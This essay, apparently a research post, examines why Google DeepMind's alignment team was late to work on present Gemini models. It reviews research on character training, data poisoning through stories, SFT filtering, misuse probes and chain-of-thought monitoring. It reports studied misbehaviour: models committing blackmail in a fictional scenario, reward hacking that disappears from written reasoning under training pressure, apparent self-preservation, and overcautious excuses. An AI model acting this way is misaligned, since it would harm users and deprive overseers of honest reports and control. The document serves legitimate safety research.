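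Even a character's body language affected which task a model chose. In another set of stories, the adviser gives good help with spreadsheets, but the narration hints that the adviser enjoys or dislikes the work. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time after reading about advisers who enjoyed spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after reading about advisers who disliked them.

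Characters who resembled the Assistant had the most influence on the model. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Characters with a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university also had more influence than otherwise identical characters with one from a less prestigious university.

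Cocola and colleagues think these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about a human adviser is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and a tendency to mention bees when someone says "don't" is unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. They suggest that the model learns to link a kind of situation with a response, and applies that link wherever its internal state is similar enough. Stories clearly still change the Assistant, so this challenges the theory more than the practice of training on stories. But a lab that generates thousands of stories would have to check them carefully, because fewer than 2% of the stories in these experiments were enough to plant a harmful habit that ordinary polite testing would miss. Mixing the stories with other data sometimes weakened the effect, so it may be weaker in a real training set, which contains a lot of other data.

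### When later training disagrees

The most discouraging results come from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, and here it used documents about an imaginary shipping office. Some documents described AI clerks who assign work to crews according to a fair charter, and others described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both rules gave the same answer, and tested them on ones where the rules conflicted.

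Training the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter led it to follow the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, so that they chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though when asked about it in conversation, it still endorsed it about as often as before.

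In work from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better answers to open questions about their values also committed less blackmail. In the shipping office, however, the stated values stayed the same while the behaviour reversed, so a lab cannot rely on asking a model about its values to learn how it will behave.

The documents were also weak at teaching rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. This was where they did worst, although the method is most attractive when developers cannot show a model what to do. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. Part of this gain came from worked examples inside the documents.

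Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In a Gemma 4 model that did not write out its reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after supervised fine-tuning but only 8% after reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. Anthropic's further training pushed in the same direction as the documents, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this finding.

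The shipping office is a simple setting, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also expect that the leading labs have better methods than the public ones the study copied. Even so, across these experiments, character training helps most when later training is consistent with it. It can fill a gap like the one in Claude 4's safety data, but we have no good evidence yet that it can withstand rewards that favour a different character.

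### What a team could have known, year by year

Marks and colleagues trace the idea to 2022, when Andreas and a writer known as janus described language models as simulators of people and other agents. That December, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. By then, a safety team could have asked which characters its model was drawing on, a question that would have suited ASAT's preference for conceptual arguments.

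By 2023, Berglund and colleagues' Pangolin had learned to speak German from descriptions alone. A team could have copied the experiment, replacing German with honesty towards its developers. It could have taken other traits from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published that May, as Nathan Lambert recounts in a lecture on the history of these methods.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found patterns inside a Claude model that were active when it read about sycophantic or secretive people. When they strengthened these patterns, the Assistant became sycophantic or secretive. A lab could have looked for similar patterns in its own models. But nobody had yet connected an assistant's character with the severe harms that ASAT exists to prevent, so a team with other priorities had a fair reason to wait.

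That reason became much weaker in early 2025. In February, the emergent misalignment result showed that a small amount of bad data could produce an assistant that talked of taking over the world. Turner's essay in March proposed building a dataset to measure the effect, comparing remedies on small models, and then having a lab try the best ones at scale. In April, Anthropic published a method for changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents. By that spring, a team at Google DeepMind had evidence of the problem, a proposal from a researcher at its own company, and a technique for carrying it out.

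The blackmail experiments and inoculation prompting provided more signs later in the year. In late 2025, Claude models began to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a researcher extracted long passages of the document from the model, and Anthropic confirmed using it in supervised training. From then on, other labs knew that a leading competitor was training a model on an account of who it should be and why. Tice and colleagues published their results in December.

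The persona selection model got its name in February 2026, and Anthropic described its methods in May. Google DeepMind published its own experiments with synthetic documents in June. That is one month after Anthropic's description, and the work must have begun earlier. The fairest estimate of how late the team was is a little over a year, counting from the spring of 2025. Counting from 2022 would give four years, but that standard would require a team to follow up every promising essay. Anthropic did not meet that standard either. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it changed Claude's safety training after an audit of Claude Opus 4 had found the failures.

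## What Google DeepMind did when it turned to current models

ASAT first turned towards current models in its interpretability research, before it took up character training. In August 2024 that research concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break down a network's internal activity into concepts people can understand. In 2025 the team dropped most of this research and moved to simpler methods, one of which now runs in Gemini.

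### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations, and in 2024 most of them thought that a single activation usually mixed several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations x into a much longer list f, whose entries are nearly all zero, and then rebuilds x from f. In the simplest version, researchers train it to minimise

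‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |f_i|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. With luck, each entry of f then stands for one concept, which researchers identify by looking at the passages that make the entry large. Nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand, so a complete list might reveal a danger in a future model that no one had thought to look for.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) tested SAEs on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt. It compared a classifier that could use only a few entries from an SAE with a linear probe, a 2016 technique that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. Both were tested on jailbreaks that were not in their training data. Smith and colleagues had expected a good SAE to have the advantage, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should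 be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training prompts. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, and the SAE classifier did worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could also match SAEs at detecting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, though it did not rule out other uses for SAEs.

Sam Marks of Anthropic thought the team was drawing the wrong lesson from the jailbreak test. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier, so the result mostly showed that interpretability doesn't help with this task, and there had been little reason to expect it would. A member of the team replied that the test was only one reason for the change. SAEs had also failed at several other tasks, they missed some concepts and distorted others, and their few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were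 as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should have been easier.

Marks thought most of interpretability's value lay in cases where researchers cannot collect data that would separate good behaviour from bad. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what it expects them to believe may give the same answer in every example people can check. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The jailbreak test could not settle the question because it came with the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. People may not be able to supply those labels for the superhuman models that ASAT is concerned with.

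The team has since taken what Shah and Farquhar call a pragmatic approach. Researchers start from an important problem, try to solve it using any information they can get from inside the model, and measure progress on a proxy task that they can score today and that resembles the task they will eventually face. Google DeepMind also recruited for a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make production models safer with such methods. The team still released a set of SAEs for outside researchers to use with Google's open Gemma 3 models.

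### Probes in Gemini

The linear probe that had beaten the SAEs led to a method Google could use to screen prompts for misuse. Developers can have a second language model read each prompt, but this may double the cost of running the service. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that the main model has to compute anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate requests by people defending their own systems.

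The simplest probe gives a prompt the score

(1/n) · Σ_j w · x_j

where n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of activations at token j, and w is a list of learned weights. This works badly for long prompts. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and everything else scores 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.5, but if the attacker hides the same ten tokens among 10,000, it falls to 0.005. Training on long prompts would help, at more than ten times the cost. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One of their designs takes the highest-scoring token, and another averages over a moving window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

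Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Referring the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either the probes or Flash did alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. The new probe designs did little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through, and the researchers think preventing such attacks may be impossible.

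These probes guard against people misusing Gemini, not against Gemini pursuing bad aims of its own. They are also partly a result of planning for the future. A probe involves many parts of the software that serves a model, so a company can't add one quickly. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, with getting the company to start on such safeguards well before it needed them.

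Interpretability researchers on the team also began investigating suspicious behaviour in existing models. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and they traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Someone who reasoned only from arguments about future AI might have taken it as confirmation of those arguments.

### Why the team changed its mind about Gemini

A larger change was Deep Alignment, ASAT's name for its work on training good principles into Gemini. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for this work. They think current models now resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress in aligning current models will often apply directly to those later ones. They also think that what happens to today's models may affect the alignment of future models. Finally, if timelines are short, a near-future Gemini might drive the research that produces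 its successors, so that Gemini would have to be aligned.

The first reason depends on what models can do, and models in 2022 could not do much AI research. Farquhar and Shah say they created Deep Alignment "in response to increased capabilities". A team that had started much earlier might have learned a lot about models too different from the important ones.

The other two reasons were available sooner. The argument that early choices shape later systems applies even to weak models, as long as each model influences the next. On short timelines, the team's April 2025 plan treated very capable AI by 2030 as plausible and concluded that a lab should have safeguards it could deploy quickly. Making sure that the next Gemini was trustworthy would have been a small step from there. So increased capabilities explain why the team eventually changed its approach, but they don't fully explain why it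 didn't do so sooner.

ASAT had also avoided Gemini's priorities because they took a lot of effort. They still do, because any safety feature has to fit around the model's many other requirements. The team now looks for projects whose results it expects to generalise to later systems, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into production.

### Where Gemini's behaviour comes from

Changing a model's behavior requires knowing which stage of training is responsible for it. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers took the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning without the rest of post-training, and compared the results with the released models.

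The researchers gave both groups several tests. In one, they posed ethical dilemmas and counted the wrong decisions and any signs that the model knew it was being tested. In another, they counted harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests that looked dangerous. In a third, the model had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it could not edit, and they recorded how often it cheated. They also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and searched the answers for problem behaviour.

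The models with only SFT behaved much like the released ones across all of these tests, which the researchers had not expected. The result is perhaps most surprising for cheating, since reinforcement learning is the stage that rewards a model for scoring well by whatever means. The researchers concluded that changing SFT could have a large effect on Gemini's safety and behaviour, and they planned to try this.

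They cautioned that the finding might not apply to other companies' models, or even to later versions of Gemini. The finding also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. Example responses for SFT often come from another model, called the teacher. If reinforcement learning gave the teacher a bad habit, the examples can pass it on, and the habit would then show up in the new model after SFT alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) observes that some traits do become more common during reinforcement learning, and offers a way to measure the pressures responsible.

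The surprise is evidence that the old policy had led the team to miss something important about current models. Google had been training Gemini models for years, yet the people planning how to align far more capable ones were wrong about which training stage gave the existing models their safety-relevant behaviour. The experiment needed access to Gemini, two rounds of fine-tuning and a set of tests, but no new theory. The result might have been different for earlier Gemini models, but the team did not know because it had not checked.

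### Deleting the bad examples

When SFT gives a model a bad habit, deleting the training examples that show the habit often works surprisingly poorly. Google DeepMind reported this in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), which considers seven possible explanations in roughly four groups.

- The filter may miss mild examples of the habit, and the model may generalise from those.
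- A teacher may pass on the habit through examples that have nothing to do with it. Researchers call this subliminal learning and expect it when teacher and student started from the same initial weights.
- In line with the persona selection model, the remaining examples may still point to a character who has the habit, whether the model met that character in pretraining or inferred it from the SFT data.
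- The responses may not be to blame. The prompts may encourage the habit or leave the right behaviour open, or pretraining may have fixed the habit so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

The researchers studied three behaviours that Gemini showed and some other models did not. When a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, Gemini expressed distress, which another model rated from 0 to 10. When summarising documents dated 2026, it sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026, which the researchers measured on 800 prompts. It also resorted to blackmail in a version of the fictional scenario that Anthropic had used on its own models.

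They then took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these habits, and collected several sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's original training data, which two other open models had written, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another. When the researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's responses, it doubted the date and committed blackmail. When they trained the same base model on Olmo's original responses to the same prompts, it largely did neither. When they also used Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teachers, a student tended to score higher on a habit if its teacher did.

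This means that these two habits came mainly from the responses, not from the prompts or pretraining. The result also counts against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the choice of teacher, so a single hidden Gemini trait can't explain all three behaviors.

The most useful result came from changing only part of the data. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those cases and Olmo's for the rest was enough to make the model doubt the year. Using Olmo's responses for those cases and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubt, but deleting the 734 cases and keeping Gemini's responses for the rest did not. Blackmail followed the same pattern for 540 prompts where one of the responses involved role-play.

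The persona selection model can explain this. Deleting the 734 examples removes some evidence for a character who doubts the date, but the other 9,266 come from the same teacher and still suggest that character. Replacing the 734 adds evidence for a different character. A simpler explanation is that milder doubts remain elsewhere in the data. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right and called their results preliminary. The comparison is weaker for blackmail than for dates, because Olmo almost never identified the opportunity for blackmail and may have lacked the ability to attempt it.

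The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles. Anthropic had explained Claude 4's behavior similarly, saying the model seemed to continue the scenario as a dramatic story. Gemini's inclination spread easily. Swapping in its responses to 89 safety-related prompts that one of the models had refused increased the blackmail, even though these responses made up under 1% of the data.

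The practical advice for labs is to replace bad responses in their training data instead of removing them, preferably with responses from a teacher model that behaves well. A lab that relied on filtering could have spent a long time cleaning its data and seen little improvement.

### Teaching Gemini 3 Flash a set of traits

In the third experiment, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), Google DeepMind tried to add good behaviour. Its methods came largely from Anthropic and from work by Li and colleagues on training models with documents about their intended character. The researchers started with a short list of traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate two kinds of training data from the list.

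One kind of training data was documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, set in a world where Gemini already had the traits. The model was trained on these during midtraining, before it learned to chat. The other kind was conversations in which the assistant's answers showed the traits. To produce them, Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a situation in which a trait mattered, answered with the trait in its instructions, and then criticised and rewrote its answer in a fresh conversation. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, as Anthropic had done.

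All the training conversations were requests for difficult advice, each with a single answer. The tests were deliberately different. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, tried over many turns to get Gemini to agree with those delusions. In others, Gemini had strong incentives to break a rule, or faced a threat to its autonomy while it had access to email. In the last, an auditing model had five turns to get Gemini to violate a particular trait and could change its approach before each turn.

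Training on the conversations improved behaviour on every alignment test, sometimes slightly and sometimes significantly. Training on the documents helped on most of them, and the two often worked better together. General ability stayed about the same. The improvements are encouraging because the tests were so unlike the training data, but the researchers did not report whether the traits survived reinforcement learning. Their first experiment gives some reason to hope so, since the rest of Gemini's post-training seemed to change its safety-relevant behaviour very little. But that experiment concerned behaviour that Gemini's usual training produced, and new traits may be less stable.

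Before reaching this result, the researchers spent many working weeks on documents that brought no benefit, and the training often badly damaged the model's abilities. Early models could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. Some tests were also misleading. A model that had lost the ability to use tools might make up an excuse for not using them, which looked like a principled refusal to do something wrong.

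Three changes seemed to help, though the researchers did not test each one separately. They started from a model that had not yet learned to chat, so it had no chat skills for the documents to erase. They also mixed in ordinary SFT data, and they replaced the bare list of traits with a fuller document that explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

They also learned how easily a set of reasonable examples can teach a model unwanted behaviour. To make the model less presumptuous, they wrote conversations in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. After training, the model asked users to clarify everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each example was fine on its own, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. The researchers built a tool that looks for patterns across a whole dataset. In the documents, it found many stories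 in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right.

Not every pattern in the training data had the effect Google DeepMind's researchers expected. More than a fifth of the training conversations began by validating the user's feelings, which seemed likely to make the model too ready to accept delusions. The researchers removed those conversations and retrained the model. The retrained model began this way 20% of the time, down from 26%, but was no better at resisting delusions.

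These details would have been hard to predict from conceptual arguments, and even with Anthropic's publications, the team had to discover many of them on Gemini. If Google had wanted this training in a particular release, the team would have had to go through the weeks of failed attempts before then. Starting late therefore delays both the final experiment and the mistakes a team needs to make with its own models first.

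### How late was it?

The length of the delay depends on whether one compares publications, research or products. Google DeepMind published only a month after Anthropic, but that gap understates the delay, because Anthropic had been using its methods for some time before it explained them, and the Gemini experiment drew on that explanation.

For research, the gap was probably about a year, counting from spring 2025. Work on Gemini began before June 2026, since it included many weeks of failed midtraining, though several people working together can put in that many working weeks in a month or two. A start in early or mid-2026 seems likely.

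When the team made its admission, there was still a gap between Anthropic's and Google's products. Anthropic had included the training in Claude Opus 4.5 by late 2025, some months after it found the failures in Claude Opus 4. If ASAT had started when the evidence appeared and worked at the same speed, Gemini could have had similar training around the same time. In July 2026, at least seven months later, Shah and Farquhar still described Deep Alignment as a relatively new area. Neither they nor the posts on the three experiments name a released Gemini model that Google trained on the synthetic documents or conversations. The Gemini Safety job that Google DeepMind had advertised a month earlier still included taking new safety training from research to production.

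The harm from waiting those months is harder to estimate. During them, Google released Gemini models with the habits that its researchers later studied. One habit, doubting the date, is a nuisance, and the researchers called the blackmail scenario highly contrived. Nobody has shown that a user came to harm because Gemini lacked this training. The delay may have mattered more for research, since the team could have learned a year earlier that SFT mattered so much and that filtering did not work well.

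### Two posts in the same month

Shah and Farquhar wrote both the summary and the hiring post in July 2026, and the two seem at first to contradict each other. They expect in the hiring post that much of the work on current AI will not generalise to the systems that matter, but they say in the summary that progress on current models has a good chance of transferring directly.

The team's doubts about work on current AI are mostly compatible with its turn to current models. In the hiring post, the team doubts "much of" this work, which leaves room for the projects that Deep Alignment selects because they seem likely to generalise. The systems the team usually has in mind are roughly as intelligent as people but much faster, and it thinks today's models have come close enough to these to be informative. The team still judges a project by its relevance to future systems, but more work on current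 models met that standard as the models improved.

The hiring post also describes how ASAT differs from its rivals, but the team can become more like them and still differ. It is then easy to understand why Farquhar and Shah admitted to being late, since they had recently started the kind of work they thought they should have started earlier and had seen how much they still had to learn.

They wrote the post to attract people enthusiastic about the focus on future systems, and none of its examples of that focus comes from Deep Alignment. A candidate who would have pressed the team to look at Gemini's character in 2025 might have read the post and applied elsewhere.

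### Gemini 4 Argon

Several subjects that ASAT works on had become part of Google's release process by October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the safety of its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring and prevention under the heading of AI control, assesses the risk of losing control, and includes an alignment assessment for cheating and for models that go beyond their instructions.

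Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, highlighted an experiment in the report on the chain of thought. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. By the end, the model used words associated with reward hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as frequent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

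This supports the second reason for Deep Alignment, that early decisions can affect whether people can oversee later models. If a lab trains one generation not to disclose cheating and then uses it as a teacher, the next may learn the same behaviour, much as Gemini 3 Flash inherited its teacher's doubts about the date. The result also limits how far the finding about SFT can be generalised. Later training may have changed the released Gemini 3 models very little, but this run shows that a training mistake can quickly change a behaviour that safety depends on.

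The third reason was that a near-future Gemini might drive AI research. Google found that parts of the work were becoming automated, but that people were still involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. If that assessment is right, the team started late but did not yet have to align a model that was already building its successor.

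## How a future focus makes a team late

Farquhar and Shah admit that ASAT's focus on future systems probably made it late, but they don't explain how. They gave the effort involved and the poor analogy with future risks as their reasons for avoiding Gemini's priorities, so those two causes are documented. Other causes can only be inferred from how the team hires, how Google builds Gemini and how training practices become established.

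### A belief that nobody tests

Suppose a team believes that methods which work on today's models will probably fail on the models that matter, so it turns down a proposal for such a method. Because the team never tries the method, it doesn't find out whether it would have kept working on the next model, and the belief is just as strong when the next proposal arrives.

A team usually notices when it has taken on a bad project, because the project fails, but it may not notice that it has turned down a good one until somebody else does the work. Google DeepMind got this kind of evidence from Anthropic's success with character training.

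ASAT's posts show that it held the belief and used it to choose projects. The team's surprise at how much supervised fine-tuning mattered in Gemini suggests, but doesn't prove, that the belief went untested for years. ASAT was still open to correction, since it dropped most of its work on sparse autoencoders after testing them and turned to Gemini's character once models had become more capable. But better models would have arrived whatever ASAT did, and ASAT could have run an experiment to check the belief sooner.

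### An example with invented numbers

A team can end up late without anyone being careless. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let the value of a project be

benefit × chance that it applies to the systems that matter × chance that nobody else does it in time

| Project | Benefit | Chance it applies | Chance nobody else does it in time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-focused | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
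| Present-system, if transfer is unlikely | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Present-system, if transfer is likely | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The two projects tie when the chance of transfer is 36%, since 10 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 1.8, the value of the future-focused project. Suppose the team thinks there is a 75% chance that the 10% figure is right and a 25% chance that the 60% figure is. The present-system project is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 3.0 = about 1.1 on average. The team rationally picks the future-focused project, knowing there is a one in four chance that the present-system project is worth 3.0 and the team is giving up 1.2.

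A decisive test of transfer would let the team switch in exactly those cases, so it is worth up to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is small next to either project. But if ten similar choices depend on the same belief, the test is worth up to 3.0, as much as the best project in the table. A team that compares projects one at a time will tend to miss this, because most of the test's value comes from improving the other choices.

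Real tests are rarely decisive, especially when the systems that matter do not exist yet. If the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the team will sometimes switch when it shouldn't, and the test's value for a single choice falls from 0.3 to 0.045. So a team can have a decent reason to skip a small, ambiguous experiment on transfer, though that reason gets weaker as more projects depend on the answer.

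Other people's work can matter more than transfer. If another lab is 90% likely to do the present-system work in time, the project is worth only 0.6 even when transfer is likely, and 1.0 when it is certain, so passing it up is not a mistake.

Delay can also erase a good project's advantage. Suppose the 60% figure was right all along, but the team takes a year to learn this, and meanwhile other researchers start on the work. If the chance that nobody else does it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the project's value drops from 3.0 to 1.8, the same as the alternative's. The team is then right to leave the project alone, but it has missed the opportunity through decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

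The formula leaves out cost, one of ASAT's two stated reasons. It also treats the two chances as independent, but projects that obviously transfer probably attract more researchers.

### Hiring people who agree

Farquhar and Shah select for enthusiasm about the future focus, so people who expect more transfer may be less likely to apply. Fewer team members would then propose the test that might change the team's mind. This is an inference, since nobody has published a survey of what ASAT's members think about transfer.

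The effect may be modest. Farquhar and Shah look for "mission alignment" in applications, which concerns whether AGI might come soon and endanger humanity. Someone can believe both and still want to work on current models. They also report significant disagreement within the team about the best plan, and say that any member can object to a project and be heard.

Shah told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that, over the previous year or two, ASAT had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", relative to people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists Deep Alignment first among its hiring priorities. Selective hiring may have slowed the team's shift to present systems, but the team is now hiring people to carry it out.

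### Getting a change into Gemini

Even after a team has changed its mind, changing the product may take a long time. Shah estimates that Gemini's weights must already meet about 100 requirements, and any new safety feature has to be compatible with them.

Shah thinks outsiders should treat an AI company as if it were apathetic about safety, even though he believes Google DeepMind cares. Everyone there is busy, so someone who wants a safety change has to say exactly what the company should do and show that it won't damage anything else.

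He advises outside researchers to talk to someone at the company before starting, and to measure how much computing power their method uses and how much delay it causes users. A method that changes the software around the model and also reads the model's internal activity is hard to introduce because it needs several teams to cooperate. A monitor that reads the model's output and alerts staff is much easier to introduce.

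New training data is also fairly easy to try. Shah said he would find a dataset compelling if it improved the measure it was meant to improve and didn't harm three others that it might obviously have damaged. But people have to know which three to check, and they learn that by working on the model. Character training consists largely of new data, so it is also fairly easy to try, but it changes the weights, which are much harder to correct after release than a filter.

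Even inside the company, a safety team that has kept away from the product may know little more about such side effects than an outsider does. This is an inference, as neither Shah nor Farquhar says that ASAT lacked the data or contacts it needed. The team had at least one strong connection in Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, who started as head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training. Its lack of practice with Gemini was probably a bigger obstacle than any lack of access.

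Shah said that the team had plenty of ideas and that implementing them was harder. If so, waiting for a better idea saves little time. AI coding tools may help with implementation, and Farquhar and Shah expect most applicants who refuse to use them to fail the engineering interviews. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Checking a change to Gemini against 100 requirements is more like reviewing than writing, so it may remain slow.

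### Practices that become hard to reverse

A late start is worse if a lab has meanwhile built its training around a different choice. Shah and Farquhar's example, the readable chain of thought, depends partly on how labs design their models. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. ASAT uses "opaque serial depth" to mean the number of reasoning steps a model can take in a row without writing anything down. This number is low in a transformer, so the model must write out some of its reasoning when a problem needs a long chain of it.

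Shah expects models to keep reasoning in text for some years because it suits the hardware. The chips that train language models are good at doing many calculations at once and bad at long sequences where each step depends on the last. But if a lab switched to a design that reasons internally, and built its data and products around that design, a safety team would find it much harder to argue for going back. No lab has reported being stuck this way, so this risk is a prediction.

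The future focus made ASAT early on chain-of-thought monitoring. When it began its monitoring experiments, it mostly heard that the chain of thought was useless because it was often unfaithful to the model's real reasoning. ASAT argued that this unfaithfulness occurs mainly on easy tasks, then tested the argument. Shah and Farquhar believe this helped persuade the industry to preserve the chain of thought, though that is their own impression of their influence.

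Readable chains of thought and character training are both opportunities with present systems. ASAT started working on chain of thought in good time because that work followed from an argument about what dangerous models would have to do. Until models improved, nobody on the team seems to have had a comparable argument for working on Gemini's character.

### When the product takes over

A team can also start on future problems too late because its current product takes up all its time. One source of this pressure that Shah described is the launch schedule. If a company requires a test before every release, its researchers have a strong incentive to make the test quick, and they can ask for only so much extra time. For dangerous abilities, Shah prefers to set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level and rely on a test run, say, a month before the release. He thinks abilities rise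 smoothly enough for this to be safe.

Critics outside the company are the other source. Shah said that some of their requests would improve safety, while others only ask a company to show its concern by giving something up. He imagined a company that boasted of spending 1,000 hours examining a model but ignored what it found. He refuses requests of the second kind because they take staff away from work that matters.

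When ASAT last described its work, in August 2024, it was doing much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework itself. Many teams across Google now share that work. If ASAT had kept all of it as the work grew, the team would presumably have had much less time for research.

Farquhar and Shah seem aware of the danger that product work could crowd out future-focused research. As implementation work grows, they plan to keep investing in the alignment of very powerful systems and want to "make sure we don't lose sight of that goal". They intend to work more on models whose chain of thought people can no longer monitor. That research is easy to postpone because no current launch depends on it. So far there is no public evidence that ASAT has dropped a future-focused project because of product work, so this remains a risk, whereas the team has admitted to being late on present systems.

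Both failures are hard to notice because a team doesn't see what it would have learned from the work it neglected, whether that was research postponed for launches or study of the current model set aside to focus on future ones.

### When early work pays

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of work to reduce existential risk depends on when people do it. He began with nearsightedness, his term for people seeing a threat less clearly the further off it is. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that another risk was more serious, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work much easier. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could well be worth less than a tenth of the same research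 done later.

He thought that other work was more valuable when done early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, skills stay useful for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. Specific research done early could still be worthwhile if it showed which direction to take. The test in the invented example is valuable in this way because its main use is to improve later choices.

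Ord was least sure about serial depth, the number of stages that must be done in order. A builder cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers there are. Ord noted that examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Character training has some serial depth. Google DeepMind's researchers had to find out why their first documents failed before they could write better ones, and some improvements may have to wait for the next full pretraining run.

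Ord's argument counts against early work on both future and present systems. In 2014, researchers focused on future systems had to guess what dangerous AI would look like, while those studying present systems had to hope it would resemble the models of the time. He advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the specific research for the decades after that. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

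Ord now thinks transformative AI may be much closer than he once did. In *Broad Timelines*, his median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends preparing somewhat more for an early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and planned as if it will arrive early. If it arrives late, methods tailored to today's models will lose much of their value, while foundational research and the training of new researchers will have time to produce results. A team that took his uncertainty seriously would keep some people on each kind of work.

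### How near are the systems that matter?

ASAT's usual target is AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In December 2025, Shah told 80,000 Hours that AI systems might take about a decade to become barely as good as human AI researchers. He compared an AI that only writes code to a microscope, a tool that helps scientists without replacing them. He said better software probably made chip designers about ten times more productive, yet progress in chips followed the same steady trend. He expected a real acceleration once AI systems began to contribute new ideas across all of AI research.

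Shah proposed to watch for this on a graph of overall AI ability, using a method that ASAT had developed with the research group Epoch AI. The line still looked straight to him. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so better training methods may explain the change without AI systems having contributed to the research.

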